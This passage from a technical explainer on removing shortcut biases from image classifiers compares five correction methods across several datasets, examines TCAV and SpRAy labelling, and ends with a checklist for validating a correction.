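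| ResNet-18, collars, RRR | 0.21 → 0.92 | 1.92 → 1.86 | 58.3% → 74.7% |
| VGG-16, collars, A-ClArC | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 82.8% → 90.4% |
| ResNet-18, hidden message, RR-ClArC | 1.00 → 0.76 | 8.19 → 0.11 | 56.8% → 71.2% |

In the first row, the score fell almost to 0 while the average sensitivity only halved, so the timestamp went from raising the logit on every image to lowering it on most. The effect of age could also have reversed, since its score fell from 0.78 to 0.13. The last row is the case described earlier, where the score stayed far from neutral although the sensitivity had almost disappeared.

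Average size is a better measure than the score, but it isn't sufficient either. In the second row, the sensitivity to collars hardly shrank, yet accuracy on people with collars rose by 16 points, nearly as much as with RR-ClArC. A CAV describes one direction in one layer, and the network can change its treatment of collars in other ways.

The size of a sensitivity also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by ten cuts every sensitivity by 90% without changing any predictions. Engineers can check for this by measuring sensitivity along random vectors of the same length as the CAV. If both sensitivities fall by the same factor, the correction has done nothing specific to the concept.

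A successful correction also makes the TCAV score less stable, because it leaves almost every image with a sensitivity near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute much of the score's variation to such borderline images. The sign of each sensitivity may then depend on which random photographs were used to train the CAV. α-TCAV, the smoother score from Schnoor and colleagues, gives these images a value near 0.5, but it would also give about 0.5 to the first invented network, where strong effects cancel out.

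### Five corrections on the same biased networks

Papers that introduce a correction method typically compare it with only a few others, and they use different datasets and networks. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five methods under deliberately hard conditions. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Bender was also lead author on the 2023 paper that introduced one of the five, counterfactual knowledge distillation. They didn't test concept distillation, so their results don't directly show how well it works. The most similar method they tested, RR-ClArC, has no teacher or prototypes and trains different layers.

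They used five datasets, each with two classes and one unwanted feature:

| Dataset | Task | Unwanted feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell dark from bright squares in generated images | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Recognise a smile | Boldness of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Recognise blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Detect cancer metastases in tissue slides | Colour cast of the hospital |
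| Follicles | Tell early from growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, each with 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the unwanted feature and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. This leaves two small groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 98 to 2 and the other evenly, so there is only one small group. Follicles has only one version, with 1,507 images and their natural imbalance, which brings the total to nine cases.

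Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each case, then applied all five methods to it. Only two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use CAVs. P-ClArC projects the concept out of the activations, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. Both included fine-tuning in this study.

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives each group a weight that grows when the group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the groups that the network handles worst. It also adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, where *C* is a constant, so the amount added for a group of 8 is seven times the amount for a group of 392. Strong weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, makes it harder for the network to memorise the small groups.

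**Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, using a balanced set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned the useful features and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. Here the balanced set had 32 images, eight per group, except for Follicles, where it had 372.

**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** makes new bias-conflicting samples. An image generator alters each picture as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. Suppose a picture shows a smiling face with a bold watermark, and fading the watermark is enough to change the prediction to "not smiling". The person is still smiling, so a teacher labels the altered picture "smiling" and the method adds it to the training set. If the generator had removed the smile instead, the method would discard the picture.

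The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used an oracle model, a network trained for the same task on balanced groups. With four altered pictures for each training and validation image, a person would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures per case, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each. The oracle also gave CFKD indirect access to balanced data that the other methods lacked. An engineer who had such a network could use it as the classifier instead of correcting the biased one.

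### What the comparison found

In the first round, every method except CFKD received the true group labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, on test images, in per cent. The last row is the plain average of the nine cases.

| Case | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
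| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
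| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
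| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD, which Bender helped to develop, had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its lead was smaller on worst group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. RR-ClArC is therefore close behind on the worst-performing groups, even without allowing for the oracle's advantage.

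RR-ClArC's results varied widely between datasets. On asymmetric Squares, it raised average group accuracy from 68.1% to 92.4%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points but didn't improve the average. CFKD also left the average unchanged on asymmetric Camelyon17, and it lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue slide is realistic requires a pathologist.

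Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised average accuracy by five points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. A correction can also shift errors to a large group. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO classified about half of the small-group images correctly but misclassified more of the large-group images. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the small groups without increasing errors on the large ones.

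DFR did badly partly because of the test conditions. In most cases the network had already memorised the 32 images, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer had almost nothing left to learn. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but setting some aside would have left fewer for training all the networks. On Follicles, where the balanced set was larger and the network classified only 81.6% of it correctly before DFR, DFR came second by average and first by worst group. The other eight cases are therefore not a good reason for engineers with a few hundred labelled images from each group to dismiss it.

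Small differences in the table mean little. The smallest test group in Blond has 165 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about four points. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images, so a few images can change the worst-group accuracy, on which four of the five methods tied at 66.7%. The study used a single starting network per case, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. It covers one architecture and two-class problems with one known shortcut each, and Delzer and Bender describe the results as practical trends, not a definitive ranking.

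### Group labels from SpRAy

Four of the five methods need group labels, which engineers rarely have. In a second round, Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts images by how the network seems to have classified them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image, either over the pixels or over the activations of a chosen layer.
2. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, and use the links to give every image a position in a space with few dimensions, where similar heatmaps lie close together.
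3. Divide the images into clusters.
4. Look at the clusters and decide which of them reflect a shortcut.

The third step was supposed to be automatic, but the standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers had to plot the images and draw the clusters by hand. They also tried many layers and settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

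Even so, the labels were consistently good only for Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. On symmetric Camelyon17, it separated the images by a black bar across some of the healthy slides instead of by the colour cast. It clustered blond faces by background colour instead of gender. The black bar and background colour may be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, which would be useful to discover, but the corrections were meant to remove other shortcuts.

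The researchers therefore ran the second round on only five cases. The cases they dropped almost certainly included asymmetric Smiling. Their text lists the symmetric version instead, but their tables contain labels and results for that version and none for the asymmetric one. Each cell gives average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy labels.

| Case | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
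|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

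RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both Smiling and Follicles, and on Follicles it fell below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Wrong labels can't explain all of these changes. RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares, where the labels were nearly perfect, and P-ClArC lost nine on asymmetric Squares, where at least 98% of the labels in every group were correct. Such large changes with so few wrong labels suggest that chance played a big part in which settings were chosen.

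Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand. The gradient-based search in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* could do part of the same work, because it finds suspicious concepts without bias labels. With a bias-score threshold of 0.7, it produced no false positives on digit networks trained without a colour shortcut, even when the audit images were biased. However, it flags concepts but doesn't sort images into groups.

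### Tuning with two validation images

Every correction has settings, which researchers usually choose by trying many and keeping those that do best on validation images. When a group has only two of these images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the comparison.

Luck can easily make a poor setting look better than a good one. Suppose a poor setting classifies 30% of each small group correctly. In a symmetric dataset, its chance of getting all four small-group validation images right is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If an engineer tries 100 such settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 56%. A good setting with 80% accuracy gets all four right only 41% of the time, so the engineer may well discard it. Real settings aren't independent,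 because they start from the same network, but the engineer can still choose a poor setting over a good one by chance.

The results of methods with more settings depend more on how those settings are chosen. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the CAV and two types of CAV, for a total of 52 combinations. RR-ClArC adds the strength and form of the penalty, and small changes to these often changed its accuracy drastically. DFR had nothing extra to tune. Group DRO had only five values of weight decay to compare, which may be why its results were steadier.

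Validation accuracy repeatedly failed to identify the version of a correction that worked best. On asymmetric Blond, it favoured applying P-ClArC after the first layer, but the sixth was best on the test images. On Follicles, the researchers used validation results to choose a filter CAV, which reached 76.6%, while a pattern CAV with the same settings would have reached 81.1%. When they tuned RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the setting ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one found with true labels. The correction had worked despite the poor labels, but validation ranked the wrong setting first.

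Engineers can't use the eight training images for validation, because the network has usually memorised them. It is best to find more bias-conflicting samples and reserve them for validation, even if this leaves fewer for the correction. The standard error of a group's accuracy is at most 5 percentage points with 100 images, compared with at most 35 with two. Where that many don't exist, engineers can sometimes make them, for example by recolouring slides or adding watermarks. Otherwise it is safer to try only a few settings, fixed in advance, than to search through hundreds.

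### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a correction

1. Before tuning, set aside separate validation and test images, ideally about 100 from every group in each. If the small groups have only a handful, treat the correction as unproven.
2. Compare the accuracy of every group before and after. Reject the correction if worst group accuracy hasn't risen by clearly more than the sampling error, or if a large group has lost more than the application can tolerate.
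3. Measure accuracy on clean images, if they exist, against a limit set in advance.
4. Compute fresh CAVs from new concept images, in the corrected layer and a later one. The average size of the sensitivity should fall by much more than it does along random vectors. Don't accept or reject a correction on its TCAV score alone.
5. Test other forms of the same bias, such as new colours or a watermark in another corner. Reject the correction if it works only on the form used to tune it.
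6. Repeat the correction with different random seeds and slightly different settings. Reject it if the improvement disappears.
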